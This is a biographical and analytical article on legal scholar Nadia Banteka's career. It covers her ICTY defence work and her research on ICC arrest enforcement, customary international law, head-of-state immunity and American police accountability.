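# Nadia Banteka: legal career, research, and writing on artificial intelligence and legal personhood

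## Education, legal practice and academic posts

Nadia Banteka is a legal scholar at Florida State University College of Law who writes on policing and the US Constitution, on international law, and on artificial intelligence. People who study AI and law read her mainly for a 2021 article and a 2024 book chapter on whether an AI system could be a legal person, meaning a human or other entity, such as a corporation, that can hold legal rights and duties. Those two pieces are a small part of her work. She trained as an international criminal lawyer, and most of what she has published since 2022 is about the American police.

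### Degrees and dissertation

Banteka earned her first law degree, a Bachelor of Laws, from the Democritus University of Thrace in Greece in 2008, finishing first in her class. Her CV (Banteka, 2022) lists a clerkship from 2007 to 2009 in the criminal defence group of the law firm Michopoulos & Partners.

In 2009 she earned a Master of Laws (LL.M.) in international criminal justice and armed conflict at the University of Nottingham, where she was also a research assistant at the Human Rights Law Centre. According to *Profile of Invited Expert "Banteka"* on ICC Forum, a website for debate about the International Criminal Court (ICC), she held a second assistantship with the Norwegian Centre for Human Rights, in a network of partners working on the court's Legal Tools project. The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It became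 one of her main subjects in the following decade.

Her other two degrees are from the University of Pennsylvania. She completed a second LL.M. there in 2012, in international law and global governance, again first in her class and on a full merit scholarship. She stayed for the Doctor of Juridical Science (S.J.D.), the research doctorate in law at US universities, which she received in 2016. For the first three years of the doctorate, she was a research associate to William Burke-White, a professor there.

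The dissertation proposed an interpretative theory of customary international law "in a Networked International Legal Community". Customary international law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty, because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Banteka listed the dissertation's fields as international law, political theory, and social network theory and analysis, and her articles on how customary rules form grew out of the same interests. One of her test cases was the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In April 2014 she gave a talk at Penn's doctoral colloquium on the role of transnational networks in the ban.

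She also wrote papers besides her thesis. A Penn Law student profile from those years, *Nadia Banteka*, lists three working papers, on the Parthenon Marbles, United Nations Security Council reform, and how the ICC could get states to arrest and surrender suspects. She had published on all three subjects by 2016.

### Defence work in the Prlić case

Between Nottingham and Pennsylvania, Banteka worked on the defence of Valentin Ćorić at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). This United Nations court in The Hague sat from 1993 to 2017 and indicted 161 people for crimes committed in the wars that followed Yugoslavia's break-up. Ćorić was one of six senior officials of Herceg-Bosna tried in *Prosecutor v. Prlić et al.*, a long war crimes case. Bosnian Croat leaders ran Herceg-Bosna during the war on territory they claimed inside Bosnia and Herzegovina. Ćorić headed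 its Military Police Administration and later became its interior minister.

Banteka's 2025 CV and her current law school describe the job as defence counsel, while Penn Law and Villanova Law, where she later taught, describe it as legal advisor to the defence counsel. Her 2025 CV lists the dates as 2009–2010, and her 2022 CV lists them as 2009–2011.

Whichever dates are right, she arrived when the trial was well under way. According to the ICTY press release *Six Senior Herceg-Bosna Officials Convicted* (2013), proceedings opened in April 2006, and the prosecution called 145 witnesses before it finished in January 2008. The defence case ran from May 2008 to May 2010, with another 61 witnesses, and closing arguments followed in February and March 2011. Dijana Tomašegović-Tomić had led Ćorić's team since June 2006, with Dražen Plavec as co-counsel from that August.

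The indictment had 26 counts: eight of crimes against humanity, nine of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and nine of violations of the laws or customs of war. The charges arose from a campaign against Bosnian Muslims in eight municipalities between 1992 and 1994. According to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Jadranko Prlić and others* (2013), soldiers of the Bosnian Croat army, the HVO, drove Muslims out of West Mostar and besieged the eastern half of the city from June 1993 to April 1994. The HVO also held thousands of Muslims, both civilians and soldiers, in a network of detention centres. Ćorić's branch, the military police, had opened one of these centres in the town of Ljubuški in June 1992.

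Officials of Ćorić's rank rarely commit such acts themselves, and the prosecution's main legal theory, joint criminal enterprise, was designed for that situation. Under this doctrine, someone who shares in a common criminal plan and contributes to it is responsible for the crimes that others commit in carrying it out. The contribution need not be large. The ICTY's *Judgement* (2013) cites an earlier appeal ruling in Mitar Vasiljević's case that a participant's acts need only "in some way" be directed to furthering the common design. Prosecutors do not have to show that those acts caused the physical perpetrators' crimes.

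An extended form of the doctrine, which the tribunal called its third category, covers crimes outside the plan that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. The indictment also relied on superior responsibility, under which a commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

The Trial Chamber convicted all six men on 29 May 2013. It found that a joint criminal enterprise had existed from about January 1993 to April 1994, and that its members meant to remove the Muslim population from Herceg-Bosna permanently. The presiding judge, Jean-Claude Antonetti, dissented on this mode of liability.

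The prosecution had alleged that the enterprise began much earlier, in November 1991. Because the judges found a later start date, the crimes that HVO forces committed in the municipality of Prozor in October 1992 fell outside the enterprise, and the judges held Ćorić responsible for them as a commander instead. They relied on the third category for rape, sexual assault and plunder. They convicted him on 22 counts and sentenced him to 16 years in prison; the other five received sentences of 10 to 25 years.

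All six appealed, as did the prosecution. On 29 November 2017, the Appeals Chamber upheld almost all the convictions and every sentence.

Ćorić won one point, on the drafting of the charges. Defence lawyers had complained since December 2004 that the indictment was vague about the positions and roles of the accused, and pre-trial judges had agreed and told the prosecution to be more specific. According to ICTY's *Trial Judgement Summary for Prlić et al* (2017), the Appeals Chamber decided that even the later version left unclear whether the prosecution was accusing Ćorić of contributing to the enterprise through his powers as interior minister, as well as through the military police. An accused person has to know the charge to answer it, and the prosecution could not show that the ambiguity had not harmed his defence. The judges therefore vacated the joint criminal enterprise convictions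 that depended on his time as minister, from 10 November 1993 onwards.

The sentence stayed at 16 years. The judgment was the ICTY's last, and the tribunal closed a month later. Banteka had left the case years before and was by then teaching in the Netherlands.

According to Florida State's faculty page, Banteka also worked as a public defender, a lawyer for defendants who cannot afford one, before she entered academia.

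### Teaching and research in Europe

Banteka's first teaching post, as a lecturer in law at The Hague University from 2010 to 2016, overlapped with her tribunal work and her doctorate. She developed and taught courses in international criminal law, human rights and public international law. For part of that time she was also a research fellow at the Dutch Bynkershoek Institute of International Law.

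Banteka held several short appointments as her doctorate ended. In 2015 she served as a legal expert on a joint project of UCLA's law school and the ICC prosecutor's office. She spent 2015–2016 at Columbia Law School on a dean's fellowship. Around the same time she was a research fellow in criminal law at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Germany.

She then became an assistant professor at Tilburg Law School in the Netherlands, a post she dates to 2016–2018 in the 2022 CV and to 2017–2019 in the 2025 one. The position combined international law with victimology, the study of crime victims and how legal systems treat them. In 2017–2018 she was director of research at Tilburg's International Victimology Institute, and one of her courses there covered victims in national and international criminal law.

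She also wrote a short commentary with Alina Balta in August 2017 on the ICC's reparations order in the *Al Mahdi* case, which concerned victims of crimes against cultural heritage. In May 2018 she took part as an expert in a meeting that Oxford University and the ICC's bar association ran in The Hague on making victims' participation at the court more effective.

### The move to the United States

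In 2018–2019, Banteka was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, a centre for studying law and new technology. The fellowship led her to work on artificial intelligence.

She was then a visiting assistant professor at Villanova University's law school in Pennsylvania from 2019 to 2021. Villanova's visiting programme gives practitioners and scholars teaching experience and mentoring before they look for permanent academic jobs. She taught criminal law and international criminal law, and added a course on artificial intelligence and law.

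Banteka took a permanent job at the University of the Pacific's McGeorge School of Law in California in August 2021. The school announced in *McGeorge welcomes three new faculty members* that she would teach criminal law, criminal procedure, and artificial intelligence and the law.

Her interests had shifted by then. Her May 2022 CV listed policing and police accountability first among her research and teaching interests and international law last, and all three of her works in progress were about the police. Reporters had also begun to ask her about American criminal cases. In late 2021 she explained to a local television station why prosecutors in Michigan had charged the parents of a school shooter, and she spoke to the *San Francisco Chronicle* about looting charges in San Francisco.

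### Florida State University

Banteka moved to Florida State University College of Law, in Tallahassee, in 2023. She was one of six new faculty members that year, according to a notice published by the Association of American Law Schools (AALS). In the notice, the school said that her research was primarily on criminal law and procedure, policing, and their intersection with artificial intelligence, and that she also worked on international law.

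Banteka has been the Gary & Sallyn Pajcic Professor of Law since she joined Florida State University College of Law. A named chair can be separate from academic rank at a US law school, and her rank was assistant professor until early 2026. On 27 February 2026, the school announced in *Promotions and Tenures Awarded to FSU Law Professors* that she had been promoted to associate professor and granted tenure, which makes an academic appointment permanent.

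She teaches criminal law, constitutional criminal procedure and the law of policing at Florida State University College of Law, according to the school's faculty page, *Nadia Banteka*. In 2024 she was the college's AALS Teacher of the Year. Her 2025 CV does not list the AI course she taught at Villanova and McGeorge among her Florida State courses. She is, however, on the faculty of the college's Institute of Law, Technology & Innovation, and the faculty page lists AI personhood among her research subjects.

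More of her recent work is about policing. Florida State University College of Law's *Professor Nadia Banteka to Present at 2026 AALS Annual Meeting* (2025) reported that the AALS had selected a panel on who may claim the power to police, with Banteka and six other scholars, for its January 2026 meeting. Florida State University College of Law's *Faculty in the News* (2026) noted in June that the *Yale Law Journal* had published her article on cross-sovereign policing.

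## International law: how rules form and how they are enforced

Banteka's early articles deal with two gaps in international law. Because there is no legislature, lawyers have to work out from what states do and say which rules bind every state. International criminal courts also have no police, so a judge in The Hague can issue an arrest warrant but cannot send officers to carry it out.

### Arrests without a police force

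The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, leaves arrests to the states that have joined it. Under Article 86 they must cooperate with the court in general, and under Article 89 they must arrest and hand over a suspect on their territory when the court asks. If a member refuses, the judges cannot punish it themselves, but they can report it to the Assembly of States Parties, in which member governments oversee the court, or to the UN Security Council.

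Banteka proposed an answer to this problem in February 2014, in an ICC Forum debate on how to secure more arrests. Her main evidence came from the ICTY, where she had worked for the defence. In the 1990s that tribunal got little help with arrests, although the Security Council had ordered all states to cooperate with it. Cooperation improved greatly in the 2000s, even though the legal duty to hand over suspects had not changed. Banteka thought a central reason was that the United States and the European Union had used incentives and sanctions while Serbia and Croatia were negotiating to join the EU.

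Banteka put the lesson in terms of game theory. Scholars had mostly treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state is tempted to break its promise to cooperate. She pointed to an earlier stage, in which governments that could all gain from a deal bargain over its terms. She argued that the ICC's prosecutor could influence that bargaining. A powerful state may dislike the court and still want a particular suspect arrested, because it has an interest in ending the conflict he is part of.

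Article 87(5) allows the court to invite help from states that have not joined. In Banteka's view, these states could do much to help without working with the court directly, by training and equipping local police, sharing intelligence, strengthening national courts, or pressuring a government that is sheltering a suspect.

In *Mind the Gap* (2016), published in the *Cornell International Law Journal*, she matched the remedy to the reason no arrest had happened. For governments unwilling to arrest, she proposed outside pressure through rewards (development aid or membership of international bodies), penalties (travel bans and asset freezes) and public condemnation. For governments willing but unable to arrest, she wanted the prosecutor to seek help from states active on human rights, through a diplomatic arm inside the office's existing cooperation division. She worked through the example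 of a relationship between the court and the United States. She also urged the prosecutor to work with non-governmental organisations that could influence governments.

A related book chapter, *An integrative model for the ICC's enforcement of arrest and surrender requests* (2016), is subtitled "Toward a more political court?" A commenter on ICC Forum had already argued against making the court more political, writing that the prosecutor should stick to her legal job because politics would only add to criticism of the court. Critics were accusing the court of pursuing only Africans, and the commenter thought that relying on powerful states with interests in Africa would make it look worse. The commenter also doubted the comparison with the ICTY, because the EU could offer membership to Balkan governments, whereas no African state was applying to join.

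Banteka answered the charge of politicisation by separating the prosecutor's role from the judges'. She wrote that the court as a whole has to be neutral, but that a prosecutor's job is to catch and convict people, and that this prosecutor already dealt with governments and the Security Council every day. The prosecutor's office could therefore conduct diplomacy without affecting the judges. She admitted that the balance was difficult. The separation protects the trial better than it protects the choice of whom to try, because the prosecutor who negotiates arrests also decides whom to investigate. A government that hands over suspects can stop doing so if the prosecutor starts investigating its allies.

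The commenter's doubt about the ICTY comparison has held up well. A contributor to a 2018 symposium also credited EU pressure with delivering the ICTY's defendants and found no concerted pressure behind ICC warrants, according to the summary in *Introduction to the Symposium on the Rome Statute at Twenty*.

The ICC's record on arrests is still uneven. Where governments were willing, as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali, they executed sealed warrants quickly, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *From Spectators to Champions* (2022). Warrants against political leaders are mostly unexecuted, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICC Prosecutor Between Strategy and Enforcement* (June 2026), which also notes that at the start of 2025 the court faced the prospect of having no future trials for the first time in its history. Philippine police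 did arrest a former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025 and send him to The Hague.

Formal complaints against states that refuse have achieved little. Askarisirchi (2025) calls the Assembly's role in enforcement "largely performative" because its resolutions are not binding, and proposes penalties imposed through the Assembly. American help looks much less likely than when Banteka wrote. The Trump administration has imposed three rounds of sanctions on ICC officials, the third on two judges and two prosecutors, according to Arab News' *Why enforcement of the Israeli arrest warrants is vital for ICC's credibility*. Banteka was right that arrests depend on what governments want, but her remedy requires powerful governments to share the court's aims, and the United States, which she used as her example, is now trying to obstruct the court.

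### How custom becomes law

Customary rules are not recorded in treaties, so the test for identifying them is very important. *Customary International Law as a Dynamic Process* (Lepard, 2022) sets out the traditional view that a rule requires both consistent state practice over an extended period and *opinio juris*, a belief among states that the law requires the practice. For example, if a government refrains from arresting a visiting president because it thinks the arrest would be illegal, its restraint counts towards a rule, but laying out a red carpet for him does not, because that is only a courtesy.

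In *A Theory of Constructive Interpretation for Customary International Law* (2018), published in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, Banteka addressed two old difficulties with this test. The first is how the elements relate to each other, such as whether strong belief can make up for patchy practice. The second is circularity. If states must believe a practice is already law before it can become law, the first states to follow it have to be mistaken.

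Courts and scholars usually identify custom either by induction, inferring a rule from examples of what states have done and said, or by deduction, deriving a rule from a general principle. Banteka treats these as the ends of a spectrum and places constructive interpretation between them.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the idea of constructive interpretation for domestic law. In his account, a judge looks for the principles that both fit a community's past legal practice and show it in its best light. A judge applying this approach to customary international law asks which rule makes the best sense of states' conduct and statements taken together. The judge then does not have to weigh the two elements of custom separately or find when states first believed they were bound.

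Banteka argues that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, already reasoned like this in parts of the 1986 case *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua complained of American military action against it, including support for the Contra rebels. The judges had to decide whether custom prohibits the use of force, although states use force often. Simply counting what states had done would not have led the judges to find a prohibition. They treated uses of force as breaches of the rule, rather than as signs that no rule existed, and inferred states' beliefs partly from their support for UN General Assembly resolutions.

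The method's drawback is that it gives judges more discretion. Two judges could agree on all the facts and still disagree about which rule shows those facts in their best light, and a losing state could fairly object that it never accepted the winning interpretation.

### Networks and the immunity of heads of state

Constructive interpretation is a method for judges to identify a rule. Banteka also wanted to explain how rules change and who changes them. Her fullest attempt, *No Longer Immune?* (*Virginia Journal of International Law*, 2019), applies network theory to the immunity of heads of state. Network theory studies how patterns of links among actors shape what spreads between them.

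Foreign authorities may not arrest or try a serving head of state for anything, official or private, until he leaves office. Opinio Juris' *Immunities of Heads of State Before International Criminal Law Proceedings* confirms that this personal immunity is still the starting point in 2026. In 2002 the ICJ applied the same protection to foreign ministers, ruling that Belgium had broken the law by issuing an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister, who was accused of international crimes. The judges added that such officials might face trial before "certain international criminal courts". They did not need this remark to decide the case, but other courts built on it. In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone relied on it to reject a claim of immunity by Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia.

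The hardest case was Omar al-Bashir, who was president of Sudan when the ICC issued a warrant for him in 2009. Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes immunity before the court, but Sudan had never joined the statute. Article 98 bars the court from asking a state to break its obligations to another state on immunity. ICC member states continued to host al-Bashir when he travelled.

After Malawi failed to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, ICC judges held in 2011 that custom no longer protected him because the international community's rejection of immunity before international courts had reached "a critical mass". In a 2014 decision about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they relied on the narrower reason that the Security Council had implicitly lifted his immunity by ordering Sudan to cooperate. The African Union, by contrast, told its members in 2009 not to help arrest him and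 declared in 2013 that no international court should try a serving head of state.

Traditional theory explains how such an exception could gain acceptance by considering only states. Banteka included all participants in the debate, such as courts, governments, international organisations and NGOs. She drew on judgments, Security Council resolutions, African Union decisions and, above all, speeches and position papers from the Assembly of States Parties. She then plotted each actor as a point in a graph and drew lines between those that interacted, using heavier lines for more intense contact.

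The average actor in her graph has 14.578 links. Two have far more, and she calls them hubs. One is the ICC, with its judges and Assembly merged into a single point. The other is the Coalition for the ICC, an umbrella group of NGOs that takes part in the Assembly's meetings.

Next she measured density, the share of possible links that exist. It was 0.331, which together with the average implies 45 actors and 328 links. Banteka compared this with a study by Habiba Habiba and Tanya Berger-Wolf of how things spread through networks. They found that in real networks with a density above about 0.25, it hardly matters who starts a spread, because nearly everyone can reach nearly everyone else. Banteka used this to explain why the campaign against immunity and the African Union's resistance to it both spread widely.

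Density cannot explain why one message won more support than the other, so she used eigenvector centrality, which scores actors higher for links to well-connected actors. The two hubs scored far higher than the rest. She inferred that anyone in the network can spread a proposal, but the others are more likely to adopt one that a hub supports.

Finally, she compared the hubs with each other. She divided the number of actors linked to both by the number linked to at least one, a ratio known as the Jaccard index:

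J(ICC, Coalition) = |shared contacts| / |all contacts of either| = 0.92

Identical sets of contacts would score 1. Network theorists call actors with such similar contacts structurally equivalent, and expect them to behave alike and have similar influence. Banteka concluded that a coalition of NGOs, which has no formal power to make law, held much the same position as a court and its member states. She predicted that if both hubs kept pressing for an exception to immunity before international criminal courts, the exception would probably become a customary rule.

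The article's legal history is detailed, and the statements Banteka collected clearly show that NGOs argued hard and in public. The numbers are weaker evidence. She does not publish her data or her rules for deciding what counts as a link, so nobody can repeat the calculation. Much of her material comes from meetings of the ICC's own Assembly, where the court and the Coalition were bound to have contact with almost everyone. The governments speaking there had already given up immunity before the court by treaty, so their speeches are poor evidence of what they thought custom required.

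The threshold is also hard to apply to Banteka's graph. Habiba and Berger-Wolf stated their results in terms of "effective density", which accounts for how readily things spread, while Banteka's 0.331 is simply the share of possible links that are present. Her graph cannot show whether the Coalition persuaded governments or repeated what they already believed, because its links run in both directions and it covers a single point in time.

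Her prediction has largely held up in the courts. In May 2019 the ICC's Appeals Chamber held that heads of state have no immunity under customary law before international courts, and Just Security's *The Absolute Clarity of International Legal Practice's Rejection of Immunity* (2023) defends the same position. Governments have been less consistent. The court ruled in 2024 that Mongolia had broken its obligations by failing to arrest Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and FIDH's *Ending Immunity, Ending Impunity* notes that several member states have cited personal immunity when refusing to arrest heads of state. The court relies on national police to carry out its warrants, and states still accept that a president is immune from foreign authorities. If custom depends on what states do, the exception to immunity is less secure than the judgments suggest.

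Banteka sets out the approach in general terms in "A Network Theory Approach to Global Legislative Action", published in the *Seton Hall Law Review* in 2020. Banteka's CV lists the paper's first presentation in November 2013.

### Other international work

Banteka's "Dangerous Liaisons" (2016), in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*, connects Security Council reform with the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Her 2019 article in the *Duke Journal of Comparative and International Law* uses the Greek neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn as a case study of the extreme right and the crime of terrorism.

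## Policing and the US Constitution

Banteka had begun to turn from international law to American policing by 2020, when she presented a paper on police mistakes at a criminal justice roundtable, a year after her article on heads of state. She published the paper in 2022. Her CV lists six articles on policing between 2022 and 2026. Her law school described them as a broader project on police accountability in *Professor Nadia Banteka's Recent Article Published in Yale Law Review* (2025). They include "Unconstitutional Police Pretexts" (2023), which deals partly with officers who claim the legal rights of crime victims, and "Policing as Injustice", the lead article in volume 63 of the *American Criminal Law Review*.

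Her research on policing partly continues her work on the ICC's unexecuted warrants. The law already forbids most of the police conduct she writes about, and she asks why officers are so rarely held accountable for it.

### Police mistakes and the exclusionary rule

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, but its text provides no remedy when police violate it. The Supreme Court created the exclusionary rule as a remedy, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of criminal trials. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914) and *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the justices treated exclusion as automatic, reasoning that the right would otherwise offer little protection.

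Since the 1970s the Court has given the exclusionary rule a narrower purpose, to deter future police misconduct, and has weighed that benefit against the harm of letting guilty people go free. This weighing led to the good-faith exception. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the justices admitted evidence that officers had found using a defective warrant, because the officers had reasonably believed the warrant was valid and excluding the evidence would not deter misconduct.

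Later decisions extended the exception to officers who relied on a statute that courts afterwards struck down, or on a court clerk's outdated records. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an officer acted on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn but not deleted from its database. The Court admitted the evidence and limited exclusion to deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct and, in some circumstances, recurring or systemic negligence.

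In *Police Ignorance and (Un)Reasonable Fourth Amendment Exclusion*, Banteka (2022) objected that judges now ask about reasonableness twice. They can find a search unreasonable, and therefore unconstitutional, and then admit the evidence because the officer reasonably thought the search was legal.

She found a solution in *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014). An officer stopped a car with one broken brake light because he thought state law required two working lights, when it required only one. He then found contraband in the car. North Carolina does not recognise the good-faith exception, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether the stop was lawful. The Court held that a reasonable mistake about the law can support a reasonable stop.

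Banteka concludes that *Heien* made the good-faith exception redundant for most mistakes of law. If the mistake was reasonable, the police did not violate the Fourth Amendment and there is nothing to remedy. If it was unreasonable, the police violated it and the judge must exclude the evidence. Banteka's approach would therefore exclude evidence obtained through an unreasonable but merely negligent mistake, which can be admitted under *Herring*.

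She also expects judges to settle more constitutional questions, because they could no longer avoid them by invoking the good faith exception. Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, also criticize the exception for encouraging judges to avoid Fourth Amendment questions. Their criticism is less sweeping than Banteka's, since they consider some uses of the exception compatible with a strongly enforced Fourth Amendment.

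Her argument is most open to challenge over the kind of mistake involved. The officer in *Heien* was wrong about the traffic code, but the police in *Davis v. United States* (2011) were wrong about the Fourth Amendment itself, because they searched a car under a precedent that the Supreme Court overruled while Davis was appealing. If reasonable mistakes about the Constitution also make a search lawful, then what police officers believe about the Constitution helps determine what it permits, and Davis would lose even the finding that the police had violated his rights.

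Some critics thought *Heien* went too far. Ngov (2018), in *Police Ignorance and Mistake of Law Under the Fourth Amendment*, pointed out that ignorance of the law ordinarily does not excuse a crime. Banteka would instead apply *Heien* more broadly. She maintains that her approach would not harm civil suits over illegal searches, and officers who make reasonable mistakes can usually claim immunity in those suits anyway.

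According to Banteka's CV, which gives no details, an Ohio appeals court cited the article in *State v. Robertson* (2023). Only the Supreme Court, not a state court, can change the federal doctrine, and in *Heien* it distinguished that case from its good-faith cases.

### Police brutality as torture

Excluding evidence does not help someone whom the police beat but never charge. In *Police Brutality as Torture*, Banteka (2023) proposed a new crime to address police brutality. Prosecutors can already charge officers with assault, battery or homicide, but in her view those laws leave too much to the judgement of officers and their departments. Victims who sue face qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier case law clearly established that their conduct was unconstitutional. Legislatures and courts had concentrated on reducing such obstacles, with little effect.

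Her model statute would apply only to public officials. It would punish acts intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering, either during a search or seizure or inside a jail or prison. The UN Convention against Torture also requires intent, severe pain or suffering, and official involvement, but it further requires that the act have a purpose, such as obtaining a confession. The existing federal crime of torture covers only acts committed outside the United States.

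A case from Chicago fits her definition closely. Berlin's *Chicago Police Torture and the Limits of Human Rights Enforcement* describes a network of detectives who tortured more than 100 suspects between 1972 and 1991 to force confessions. Almost all the suspects were Black men, and courts wrongly convicted many of them, some of capital offences. The detectives were public officials, and their victims were in custody, which is a form of seizure. The detectives' methods included electric shocks and suffocation. Because they used pain to extract confessions, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving that they intended to cause it.

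Jon Burge, the commander at the centre of the scandal, went to prison for lying about the torture because too much time had passed to prosecute him for the torture itself. Under Banteka's statute, a timely prosecution could have led to a conviction for torture, and department policy would not have determined whether his conduct was a crime. But a new offence needs a long enough limitation period and a prosecutor willing to use it. It also would not remove the difficulty of getting courts and elected officials to act for marginalised victims, which Berlin says is partly why the torture went on for so long.

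Most police violence also fits the definition less easily. An officer who chokes or shoots someone during an arrest will usually say that he meant to subdue the person or protect himself. The prosecutor would have to prove that he intended severe pain. Banteka presents her statute as an objective standard, but this requirement makes the officer's state of mind central again.

Levine (2021), in *Police Prosecutions and Punitive Instincts*, had already objected to relying on prosecutions at all. She argued that they legitimise the criminal justice system while showing the same racism and ineffectiveness as the rest of it. Banteka's statute meets part of this concern, since prosecutors could not use it against private individuals, but they could still be unfair in choosing which officers to charge. *Does Criminalizing Torture Deter Police Torture?* (2020), also by Berlin, gives Banteka some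 support on deterrence. It uses a global dataset to argue that national criminal laws are more likely to deter police torture than treaties or constitutional provisions are.

### Police vigilantism

The torture statute would depend on the defendant's status as a public official. In *Police Vigilantism*, Banteka (2024) shows how unstable that status can be.

A vigilante is usually someone who enforces the law without legal authority. Banteka uses a wider meaning, which includes conduct that courts have approved. She borrows the term "shadow vigilantism" from the legal scholar Paul Robinson, who applied it to people who lose faith in the legal system and undermine it from within. She argues that police officers do this through "identity shopping", in which they present themselves as state officials or as private citizens, whichever gives them the better legal position.

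Her clearest example is Peter Peraza, a Florida sheriff's deputy who shot and killed Jermaine McBean while on duty. McBean was having a mental health crisis and was holding an air gun outside his apartment complex. Florida has a separate law on when police may use force in making an arrest, but Peraza relied on the state's "Stand Your Ground" law, which protects any "person" who uses deadly force in self-defence under certain conditions. The trial judge dismissed the manslaughter charge, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2018.

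Officers can also make arrests as private citizens. In *United States v. Layne* (1993), a federal appeals court upheld a warrantless arrest that a sheriff made outside his jurisdiction because Tennessee law allowed citizen's arrests.

The officer in *Bracken v. Okura* (2017) tried the opposite approach. He was working off duty as a hotel security guard, in police uniform. A man who said other guards had assaulted him sued the officer for failing to stop them. To seek qualified immunity, the officer's side told the court that he had "absolutely" acted with state authority.

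Banteka traces this double identity to the history of policing. Early American constables and watchmen worked with little regulation, and businesses often paid police for protection. In the South, slave patrols had powers that other civilians lacked, including the power to enter homes. Reformers professionalised the police in the twentieth century, and courts gave officers new duties and immunities. But officers also kept the legal privileges of private citizens.

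American courts generally apply the Constitution to governments and leave private conduct to other law. Under this "state action" doctrine, judges must classify each use of force as public or private. Banteka sees an officer's status as a matter of degree, like the setting on a dimmer switch, and thinks the classification should matter much less. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, she wants courts to presume that the state is always involved, because its laws determine who may use force. If an off-duty officer killed someone, the court would ask whether the Constitution allows the law that authorised the killing.

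On this view, an officer's force is public when it rests on power that the state has delegated, regardless of the officer's shift, uniform or employer. Banteka's model is the appeals court's ruling in *Bracken*. Although the officer claimed state authority, the judges refused him immunity because he had been serving the hotel's security interests. She also wants legislatures to say more clearly when police conduct is public or private.

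Sunstein's premise is too broad because state law also permits ordinary people to defend themselves and make citizen's arrests. If legal permission is enough to make force public, a shopkeeper who detains a thief is also exercising state power. Banteka needs a way to identify delegated police power, and she rejects uniforms, badges and oaths as sufficient tests.

Some of Banteka's cases also do not show officers choosing an identity to their advantage. In *Abraham v. Raso* (1999), the finding that an off-duty officer had acted with state authority helped the plaintiff, because the civil rights claim required that finding.

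Banteka goes further, suggesting that vigilantism may be so much a part of policing that the institution should be abolished. The scholar Shawn Fields has warned that civilian replacements might face fewer constitutional limits than the police. Banteka replies that the existing limits protect people less than they appear to. This reply weakens the case for the present system but does not show that a replacement would protect people better.

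### Joint federal and state policing

Officers can switch between governments as well as between public and private roles. Federal agencies deputise state and local police to work on joint task forces, which gives the officers federal powers while they remain employees of their own departments. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, this model spread from drug enforcement to gangs, fugitives, terrorism and border security. The federal government gets more officers, and local departments get money, training and access to federal equipment and intelligence.

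In *Cross-Sovereign Policing and the Constitutional Crisis of Accountability*, Banteka (2026) argues that these arrangements make it hard to tell which government is responsible for an officer's conduct. A city officer on a federal raid may escape both civil liability and local discipline. A federal agent working inside a city department may use the department's credentials without being under its control.

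The difficulty arises because Americans sue state and federal officers in different ways. Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, allows suits against people who violate constitutional rights "under color of" state law, meaning while using state authority. The Supreme Court allowed a damages claim against federal officers in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971) but has since refused to extend that decision to new situations. Nahmod explains in *When Do State and Local Law Enforcement Officers Act Under Color of Federal Law?* that a local officer who acts under federal authority falls outside Section 1983.

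Hamdi Mohamud, for example, was a teenager when Heather Weyker, a Minnesota police officer on a federal task force, arranged her arrest. She alleges that Weyker lied to protect a witness in a sex-trafficking investigation. According to the Cato Institute's *Mohamud v. Weyker*, a federal appeals court held that she could not bring a *Bivens* claim, but left open whether she could sue Weyker as a local officer. The trial court then dismissed that claim too, because Weyker was cross-deputised and had not acted under state law.

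Institute for Justice's *Appellant Hamdi Mohamud's Brief* (2023) says that even the US Solicitor General, arguing for the federal government, had suggested that Section 1983 might apply. It adds that the trial court also refused Mohamud's request for discovery, the process for obtaining evidence from the other side. In January 2026, Norman, Clase and Chenoweth, in *Brief Amicus Curiae of the New Civil Liberties Alliance*, supported her request for the Supreme Court to hear the case.

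If Minnesota had charged Weyker with a crime, she could have asked to move the case to federal court and claimed Supremacy Clause immunity, which limits state prosecutions of federal officers so that states cannot use criminal charges to obstruct federal policy. Banteka says that courts have extended this immunity to joint policing. But Godar (2026), quoted in *US cities increasingly compelled to police abuses by immigration agents*, notes that it applies only to officials acting reasonably within their lawful federal duties. Lying to secure an arrest should fall outside that limit. The immunity is therefore a weaker barrier to prosecuting Weyker than the civil rulings are to suing her, although a conviction would not compensate Mohamud.

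Banteka's abstract lists eight reforms. Three would change federal law:

- a test for Section 1983 based on an officer's actual function;
- a new right to sue over misconduct in joint policing;
- a narrower Supremacy Clause immunity, based on the doctrine's history.

The functional test applies most directly to Mohamud's case, because federal deputation alone would no longer settle the question. The other five proposals are fiduciary duties to disclose joint arrangements, public registries of deputised officers, state laws that set conditions on cooperation, agreements between states, and state-law suits for constitutional violations.

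The strongest objection to her diagnosis is that the gap may be too narrow to count as a "constitutional crisis". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether task-force officers can act under state law, and the Supreme Court could resolve much of the problem by deciding that they can. One of those courts, the Ninth Circuit, clarified its test in 2025, according to JSH's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Test For Joint Federal-State Task Forces*. The Federal Tort Claims Act also allows some suits against the federal government, though claimants must act within two years.

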